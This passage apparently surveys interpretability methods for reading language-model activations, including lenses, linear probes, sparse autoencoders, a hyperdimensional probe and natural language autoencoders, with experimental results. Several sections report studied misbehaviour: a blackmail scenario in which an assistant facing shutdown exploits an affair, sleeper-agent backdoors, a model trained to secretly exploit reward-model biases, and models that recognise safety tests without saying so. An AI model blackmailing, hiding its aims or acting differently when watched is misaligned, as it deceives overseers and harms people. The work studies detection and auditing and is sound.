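The researchers compared the lenses in a scenario where an AI assistant reading a company's emails learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. At one point the J-lens showed "black", while the template lens showed "blackmail". Whole words also worked better for interventions. When a question asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the templates for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for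 "tch" and "beeth" didn't. In 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens found fewer of the intermediate words as their length increased from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

The template lens has its own drawbacks. It needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word, and it can find only words on its list. It sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, and some words rank near the top on many texts they have nothing to do with. In the last layer, the word the model went on to use was among the top ten readings only 67% of the time.

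The second method, the *oracle lens*, doesn't need a fixed list of phrases. One additional model proposes a set of phrases for an activation, and another turns each phrase into a direction like those of the template lens. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when a positive combination of these directions rebuilds the activation well. The second model stays fixed during this training, which makes it harder for the two models to develop a code that hides information in the phrases. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average. This isn't comparable with the 10% for the J-space, because the 31% is for activations rescaled so that every direction varied equally.

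At the end of an email in the blackmail scenario, the oracle lens produced "personal leverage over him" and "expose his affair and", which are much more informative than "black". For a piece of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which accurately describes the bug. At most positions, however, its phrases resembled the next few words of the text. Comments on the situation appeared mainly at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages. When the model continued writing from those same points, its continuations contained none of these comments.

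## Does it help to choose the concepts in advance?

Researchers have to work out what the output of a lens or autoencoder means, whereas they choose the concept a probe is meant to detect before training it, so the probe's output is already labeled.

A probe can stand for a concept that isn't a single token, such as "black hole", "the subject is plural" or "this statement is false", as long as someone can sort texts into those that fit the concept and those that don't. But the probe may measure something other than the concept it is named for, and it may learn during training to do the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations.

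### Training a linear probe

The usual way to fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* of a linear probe is logistic regression. It converts the probe's score into a number between 0 and 1,

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and brings this number as close as possible to 1 for texts about Mexico, say, and to 0 for the others. A cheaper recipe skips the fitting and uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as *w*.

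Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues successfully applied the less demanding recipe in 2024 to a *sleeper agent*, a model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team built a direction from pairs of prompts in which the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was answered "yes" or "no". These prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, but the direction still separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

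The direction works well as an alarm, but that is weak evidence that it represents danger. MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

### When the probe learns the task

A high score on new texts can come partly from the probe's own training. To estimate how much, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags. They then repeated the training with a *control task* that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

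| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

*Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies. The large network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, and it can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Even the linear probe memorised many random tags.

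Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

The control score can depend on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used a model with random parameters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "run" can be a noun or a verb. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't measure how much of the score came from the probe alone.

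*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure, which covers both how accurate a probe is and how complex it has to be. By this measure, an activation represents a property more clearly if a simpler probe can extract it.

### Plain probes against autoencoder features

If autoencoder features correspond to a model's concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer training examples than one that uses thousands of raw activation coordinates. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether ChatGPT wrote a text.

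For each task, the data were Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token. The autoencoder probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. It was compared with logistic regression on the raw activations and with four other standard methods.

To avoid picking a winner in hindsight from so many methods, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. With plenty of balanced data, this researcher chose an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than when autoencoder probes weren't an option. Adding them didn't help with few examples or unbalanced classes either. Plain logistic regression also did better on average than autoencoder probes when some training labels were wrong,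 or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

One feature that failed was described as firing on mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it never fired on the French phrase.

An earlier study by Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show that a weak baseline can produce such an advantage. When they let the autoencoder probe use features from every token, it beat plain probes that used only the last token in 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. When they also let the plain probe combine information from every token, the share fell to 8.7%. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing every disagreement between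 studies to weak baselines, since the studies also differ in features, classifiers and datasets.

The gap remains even when the data isn't messy. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) made artificial activations from known features and measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most cases and raises few false alarms. Plain probes averaged 0.974, and the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. On the 113 real datasets, the newer autoencoders in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) improved only marginally on existing ones.

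Probing can still help name features. The best single feature for recognising Italian subjects had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about names of researchers and scientific authors. The labelled dataset described this feature better than the labelling model had.

A name chosen in advance can also be wrong. In the task of distinguishing ChatGPT text from human text, one of the most useful autoencoder features fired mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space, so a probe named "written by AI" could score well by detecting punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed the problem through the feature, but they could also have found it without an autoencoder, because the plain probe responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

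### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A probe can correctly detect a property that the model does not use. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied the relation between a concept and a broader one that includes it. In Qwen3-14B, linear maps often recovered the broader concept reasonably well, but changing the activation along the same directions only weakly affected the model's output.

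In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single probe that separates true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use something along that direction, but this result doesn't show which part.

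An autoencoder splits the probe's score into contributions from single features:

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i s_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Here *sᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *dᵢ* is its direction. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely their directions align with the probe, measured by the size of *w* · *dᵢ*. They also ranked them by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. That is more than chance would give, which is fewer than one, but most of the features aligned with the probe were not the ones the output was most sensitive to.

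They then removed sets of 16 features, and measured how many answers changed and how far the probe's own score moved:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest on the sensitivity list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

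The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score three times as much as those high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. Alignment is a poor guide because it ignores whether a feature fires. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0 contributes nothing to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 10 contributes 3. When Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account, 16 features had nearly the same effect as the whole direction.

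The paper's title somewhat overstates the result, because this probe's direction did affect the output. The attempt to explain the probe from its weights alone failed. The intervention also did not make the model honest. In one test on 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The main results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

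### A vocabulary of random vectors

An ordinary probe tests for one concept, so searching for thousands of concepts takes thousands of probes. Even then, a list with "Mexico", "Denmark", "krone" and "peso" doesn't show which currency belongs to which country. Bronzini and colleagues designed the Hyperdimensional Probe to solve both problems by translating an activation into a code in which a researcher can look up concepts and the links between them.

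The code starts with a fixed list of concepts. For the analogies, the list is the 2,996 different words in the dataset. Each word gets a random vector of 4,096 numbers, each either 1 or −1. Two such vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that typically differs from zero by about 0.02.

Two operations combine these vectors. *Binding* links two concepts by multiplying their vectors number by number, written ⊙. The result resembles neither of them. *Bundling* adds vectors together, and the sum resembles each of its parts. After bundling, the method keeps only the sign of each number, so that the code again consists of 1s and −1s. The code for the running example is

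$$y = \mathrm{sign}\big(\text{Denmark} \odot \text{krone} + \text{Mexico} \odot \text{peso}\big)$$

To find out what *y* links to Mexico, we multiply *y* by the vector for Mexico again. Since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, the second multiplication undoes the first, so this step is called *unbinding*.

The method doesn't require the language model itself to work this way, but *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu et al.) reports experiments suggesting that GPT-2 uses similar operations.

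### "Mexico, peso" by hand

Eight numbers per concept are enough to follow the arithmetic. This version leaves out the final step of taking signs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| krone | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Denmark ⊙ krone** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mexico | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
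| peso | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Mexico ⊙ peso** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Sum of the two pairs** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **Sum ⊙ Mexico** | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The dot product of the last row with "peso" is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. With "krone" it is −2 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 0, and with "Denmark" and "Mexico" it is also 0, so the answer is "peso". Multiplying the sum by "Denmark" instead would give "krone".

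Unbinding with Mexico turns the Danish pair into Denmark ⊙ krone ⊙ Mexico, which resembles nothing on the list and acts as noise. If the vectors had only eight numbers, such noise could easily look like a concept by accident. With 4,096 numbers, a cosine similarity of 0.1 is more than six times the typical size of an accidental one. Bronzini and colleagues count a concept as present when its similarity is above 0.1.

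### From activations to codes

The steps so far don't use the language model. To bring it in, Bronzini and colleagues gave each model texts such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :" and took the activations at the last token, from the middle layer to the final one. They grouped these activation vectors into five clusters by similarity and added up the cluster averages. For OLMo-2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, this reduces 168,960 numbers to 5,120. This avoids having to choose a layer, but the result no longer shows in which layer a concept appeared.

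A neural network, the *encoder*, then learns to turn the compressed activation into the correct code, including the missing word "peso". It has 55 to 71 million parameters, depending on the model. Swapping the words within pairs and making similar changes turned the 114,099 texts into 395,944 training examples.

On texts it hadn't seen, the encoder for Llama-3.1-8B got 94% of the signs right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the correct code. This is a clear improvement on the relevant comparison, a baseline with scrambled activations, which got 75% and 0.50. The baseline probably beat random guessing, which would get about 50% and 0, by outputting values close to −1 almost everywhere. When two bound pairs are added, half of the positions sum to zero. If the method sets these to −1, three quarters of every code consists of −1s, and an encoder that always outputs −1 scores exactly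 75% and 0.50. Bronzini and colleagues found that the outputs for scrambled activations were nearly constant and close to −1.

### Results on six models

For the main test, the researchers reworded the analogies as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and measured how often each method found the missing word. For token readings, they projected the activations from the same layers onto the vocabulary, and for autoencoders, they looked at the 10 or 100 strongest features.

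| Model | Token reading | Autoencoder, top 10 | Autoencoder, top 100 | Hyperdimensional Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 30% | 6% | 40% | 69% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 41% | 21% | 86% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 60% | 93% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 59% | 75% | 92% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71% | 53% | 89% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 60% | 92% | 87% |
| **Average** | **54%** | **46%** | **82%** | **83%** |

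In 76% of the analogies, the probe recovered exactly the linked pair, such as Mexico and peso, and in 12% it found no concept at all. In the roughly 30% of cases where token readings produced none of the relevant concepts, the probe recovered the pair 57% of the time and found nothing 28% of the time. For "king is to queen as son is to", OLMo-2's most likely next token was a question mark, and "daughter" ranked 37th. The token reading found no relevant concept, but the probe found "son" and "daughter".

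The probe was much less successful with arithmetic and category analogies. Averaged over Llama 4 Scout and OLMo-2, it found nothing in about 90% of arithmetic analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", and 35% of category analogies, such as "limousine is to car as monorail is to". For the other kinds, it found nothing in 1% to 7% of cases. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and category relations need more abstract reasoning, and that the models' representations are empty in these cases. The encoder may also have learned arithmetic less well, because arithmetic made up only 6% of the texts. The largest of the seven arithmetic groups had 2,918 training examples, compared with 21,801 for the capitals of countries.

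A second experiment used questions about Wikipedia passages. Here the list contained nouns, verbs and adjectives from the questions and answers, and the code was a plain sum without links. The encoder for Llama-3.1-8B reached a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to the correct code, compared with 0.24 for scrambled activations.

Once the model had written its answer, the concepts' similarity to the question had fallen by 4.8% overall and by 8.0% when the answer was wrong. In one example, the question was what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from. Llama's answer was "water and heat" instead of solar energy and water, and the concept "hydrogen" had disappeared from the reading. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may occur because the model loses information about the question. This is possible, but the correlation between the quality of an answer and the share of the question's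 concepts that remained was only 0.2, and nobody tested whether restoring those concepts would improve the answers.

### Did the encoder learn the pairs?

The main doubt about the 83% is that the encoder may have supplied the word "peso" from memory rather than read it from the activation. The new template changes the wording of the analogies but not the word pairs, and during training the encoder repeatedly had to output Mexico ⊙ peso for activations from texts about Mexico and currencies. It could therefore output "peso" for a test activation that contains only "Mexico" and "currency". A large nonlinear network is also the kind of probe that Hewitt and Liang found could memorise random tags almost perfectly.

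This matters most where the probe seems most impressive. In about half of the analogies, the right word wasn't among Llama 4 Scout's five most likely next tokens, yet the probe recovered the pair in 70% of these cases. The model may have found the answer without being about to output it, or the encoder may have filled it in, and the results fit both explanations.

Bronzini and colleagues recognise the risk and report two controls for Llama-3.1-8B, where the normal score is 89%. The probe found the target in 8% of cases when they scrambled the activations, and in 10% when they unbound the code with concepts unrelated to the text. These results show that the probe needs a real activation and a relevant concept to unbind with, but not that the activation contains "peso", because scrambling also removes "Mexico".

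Even 8% is far above the 0.03% that guessing among 2,996 words would give. Part of this difference may come from the search procedure, which tries unbinding with several concepts from the text and picks the best by comparing the results with the words in the text and the target. Someone with a real question wouldn't know the target. This probably has a limited effect on the main result, since 80% of the chosen unbindings used the obvious word, such as "Mexico".

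The paper presents these controls as following Hewitt and Liang, but their kind of control task would train a new encoder on random pairs, such as Mexico always linked to "violin". If that encoder found "violin" in the reworded analogies, it could only have memorised the link. Another test would leave some pairs out of training. "Mexico" could still appear with its capital and "peso" with another country, but the two words would never appear together. If the probe then found "peso", the link would have to come from the language model. The existing results contain some direct evidence of memorised links. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word paired with its partner from a different kind of analogy, such as a country with its language instead of its currency.

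The comparison with autoencoders is also less informative than it looks. Bronzini and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on the analogy texts alone, with 4,096 to 20,480 features, and named each feature by its top ten projected tokens. A low score could come from the features, the narrow training data or the names. The top-100 score may instead be too high, because a hundred features have up to a thousand tokens between them, and one may match by chance.

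Bronzini and colleagues don't compare their method with an ordinary supervised probe, arguing that the two are too different for a direct comparison. But one could train a plain classifier on the same compressed activations to choose among the 2,996 words. It couldn't represent links, but it would show whether the random vectors help to find the missing word. The 113-dataset study is a good reason to want this baseline.

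The main method also can't test whether a model uses what the probe finds, because the encoder turns activations into codes but can't turn codes back into activations. The researchers trained a separate two-way version for eight languages and used it to steer text from one language to another. Its success rate ranged from 20% to 96%, depending on the language pair. So codes of this kind can steer a model, but the experiment didn't test the links found in the analogies.

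### Nothing outside the list

The list of concepts isn't limited to tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Black hole" could have its own random vector as easily as "peso", and so could "insult aimed at a group", one of the applications that Bronzini and colleagues propose. Adding the vector takes no effort, but the encoder also needs training texts in which a person or program has marked the concept. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can't extract a concept that was absent from its training data.

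In the analogy about the king's son, the autoencoder for OLMo-2 returned "man", "human", "girl", "boy" and "gender". The comparison counted all of these as irrelevant because none is one of the four words in the analogy. Yet "gender" describes the analogy well, and the autoencoder returned it without anyone having specified it in advance.

For a known risk, a fixed list of concepts may be enough for monitoring. To detect a particular kind of deception, for example, someone can collect examples, train a probe, and check it with control tasks and interventions. But an auditor who doesn't know that a model mentions whales after a secret string has no reason to put "whale" on the list, so the list could miss this behavior.

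## Can a model describe activations in free text?

Language models can write about many subjects without a predefined list of concepts, so researchers have tried giving a model an activation and having it describe the contents in ordinary sentences. The description isn't limited to single tokens, and nobody has to label it afterwards. But the model writing it has also learned a great deal about the world, so it can produce a plausible description whether or not the activation supports it.

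### From patched prompts to activation oracles

The simplest method, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), needs no training. A researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into a run on a different prompt, designed to make the model describe the activation. For example, one could copy the activation at the final "to" of "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and insert it in place of X in a prompt such as "X is about". The model continues the text as if it had computed the activation itself, so it could in principle write "the currency of Mexico".

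Models can describe activations in free text to some extent without being trained to, but training makes them much better at it. In 2024, Pan and colleagues developed a training method called LatentQA. They start with conversations in which an opening instruction steers the assistant, for instance by telling it to work quantum mechanics into its answer. They pair activations from each conversation with questions whose answers follow from the instruction, then train a model to answer the questions when given the activations.

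Karvonen and colleagues named such models *activation oracles* in December 2025. They showed that an oracle answers questions better if it first trains on a more general task, such as recovering the text that led to an activation.

Researchers can train oracles only on questions whose answers they already know, which cover a narrow range of what activations might contain. An oracle can also use the question itself to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They found that simple rewordings, such as changing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. Asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently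 invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The oracles' training data was narrow, which probably made both problems worse.

### A description that has to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but with a few paragraphs of text in place of the features. One language model, the *describer*, turns an activation into text. A second, the *rebuilder*, must recover the activation from this text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor.

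The describer is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt is always the same and asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace its input vector with the activation multiplied by a constant. The describer then generates up to about 500 tokens.

The rebuilder is a copy of the same model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with a constant turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate *ĥ* of the original. The score for the round trip is the fraction of variance explained:

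$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from ignoring the description and always using the average activation *h̄*. Always using *h̄* therefore scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first scale every activation to length one. If the average of the scaled activations has length 0.6, the denominator is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and an NLA with an average error of 0.192 has an FVE of 1 − 0.192/0.64 = 0.7.

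A description full of false statements can still have a high FVE if the rebuilder has learned which parts to rely on. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true.

### Training on summaries, then on reconstruction

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense, because it has never received a vector from a middle layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, for which they cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each shortened text and lists the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. The describer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the rebuilder learns to do the reverse. This step alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

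Opus 4.5 never receives the activation, so the warm start trains the describer to write what Opus 4.5 predicts the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions steer the answers and introduce unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the describer according to how well the rebuilder recovers the activation:

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2$$

Suppose the describer writes two descriptions of the activation in the running example. The rebuilder reconstructs the activation with a squared error of 0.30 from "a list of currencies" and 0.18 from "an analogy between countries and currencies, with Mexico's still to come". Training makes the describer more likely to write descriptions like the second. The rebuilder trains at the same time, by ordinary regression from the descriptions to the activations. Training also penalises the describer for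 drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. To check whether training improves the content, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set up five tests in which they knew something the activation should contain, such as the occupation of a user who had hinted at it. Scores rose with the FVE for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, Opus 4.6's descriptions went from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

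### Editing a description

Since the rebuilder can turn any text into a vector, a researcher can edit a description and use the result to steer the model. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the rebuilder *R* and added the difference to the activation *h* at the line break:

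$$\Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation (α ≥ 0.5), the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

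The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector may simply promote that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description at one token of the system prompt so that even numbers were penalised instead. The edit didn't add any number, but steering with the difference still made odd answers much more common than steering with a random vector did. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt and apparently didn't reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

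Both experiments are better evidence about the rebuilder than about the describer. A vector that points from "rabbit" to "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the original description was correct only by chance. One could test this by adding the same vector at positions whose descriptions don't mention a rabbit.

### From a strange answer to faulty training data

The language-switching case is more convincing, because the researchers could check the conclusion against something outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The word "vodka" in one message probably didn't cause the switch to Russian, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

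In all five conversations examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently represent the user as really being a native speaker of that language.

This suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. Searching the training data turned up such examples. An activation oracle would have been less useful here, because before reading the descriptions nobody had a reason to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian.

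In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then went back to its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem, and it outweighed the one for the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

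### Suspecting a test without saying so

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, but they may also recognise a test without writing it down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

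Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such unspoken awareness in seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of Opus 4.6's response. A grader model then flagged the transcript if any description indicated that Opus 4.6 was taking a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader model's judgments matched theirs 97% of the time.

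The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Anthropic reports that the method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations on its website.

These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 4.9% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of transcripts with 50 descriptions each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 5% as a rough threshold because the method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The researchers recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions, not as estimates of how often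 the model suspects a test.

They also made test prompts more realistic, for example by rewriting a chemistry exam question as a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The flagged share stayed the same or fell in all eleven evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance. Steering the model towards a direction for "this is a test" raised the share in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.

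Steering gives better evidence than making the prompt more realistic. Descriptions of SWE-bench problems sometimes named the benchmark, but a describer that knows SWE-bench could recognise it from an activation that contains only details of the code. Making a prompt more realistic removes such clues for both the describer and the model. Steering alters the activations directly and leaves the prompt unchanged, though it can also affect the text the model then writes.

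In a test of whether the model resorts to blackmail, which used the same kind of scenario as Gurnee and colleagues, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being tested more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion. The descriptions covered only fifty of several thousand tokens, so they could easily miss the sentence where the model stated its suspicion, but even descriptions of tokens right next to that sentence showed no sign of it.

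### An audit without the training data

The most demanding test of NLAs is an auditing game with the model that hides its aim of pleasing its scoring system. Gurnee and colleagues also read this model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, with the Jacobian lens. It was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases in such systems, including one against sending users to doctors, and then learned to exploit 47 of them.

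The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about this game. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search through the training data. To win, it had to establish that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in the scoring system, not just list the habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two of the researchers had adjusted its instructions until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

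In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded only when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. An auditor of a real model may not know which documents matter or may lack access to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both the NLA and the sparse autoencoder only on general text.

Agents that couldn't search the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions across the answer, and found one that described this as a known bias of reward models. Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name. Such references were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

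The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. It didn't reliably raise the success rate in any condition. The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the habits, but it did tie a habit to the common cause.

When training data is available, it can be a better source than descriptions. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, and the NLA gave them no advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA helped them.

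With a success rate of 12% to 15%, most audits still failed. The result also depends on the layer. The NLA in the game read activations from just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model often described particular biases but not the general idea of exploiting a scoring system. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose, and training an NLA for each one would take a lot of compute.

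### Whose knowledge is in the description?

The describer in the auditing game started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. An activation that contains only "chocolate" and "recipe" might be enough to make it write about biased reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training bringing out knowledge the model already had. For an auditor, it may not matter whether the clue came from the activation or the describer's weights, since both come from the model under investigation. But the source matters for the claim that the model was *thinking* about the study while it wrote the recipe.

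One could test this by running the same describer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate in a recipe because the user asked for it. If the description still mentions the Oxford study, the idea came from the describer.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that a describing model can pass some of the tests researchers use to evaluate methods that describe activations in text, even when it gets only the input text and no activations. A good score on those tests therefore can't show that the model reads activations. The paper also finds that when the describing model has knowledge the target model lacks, the describing model produces made-up answers based on that knowledge.

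The same problem arose with the Hyperdimensional Probe, whose encoder may have produced "peso" from its own stored knowledge. Using a copy of the target model as the describer narrows the knowledge gap between the two models but makes it harder to tell which of them a statement came from.

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that everything in a description was in the activation. Suppose an activation contains "Mexico" and "currency" but not "peso", and the describer adds "peso" whenever it finds the other two. The rebuilder can learn that "peso" in a description goes with activations containing "Mexico" and "currency", so the addition doesn't lower the reconstruction score. Training discourages only statements that make the activation harder to recover, so it doesn't discourage correct inferences from the activation's contents.

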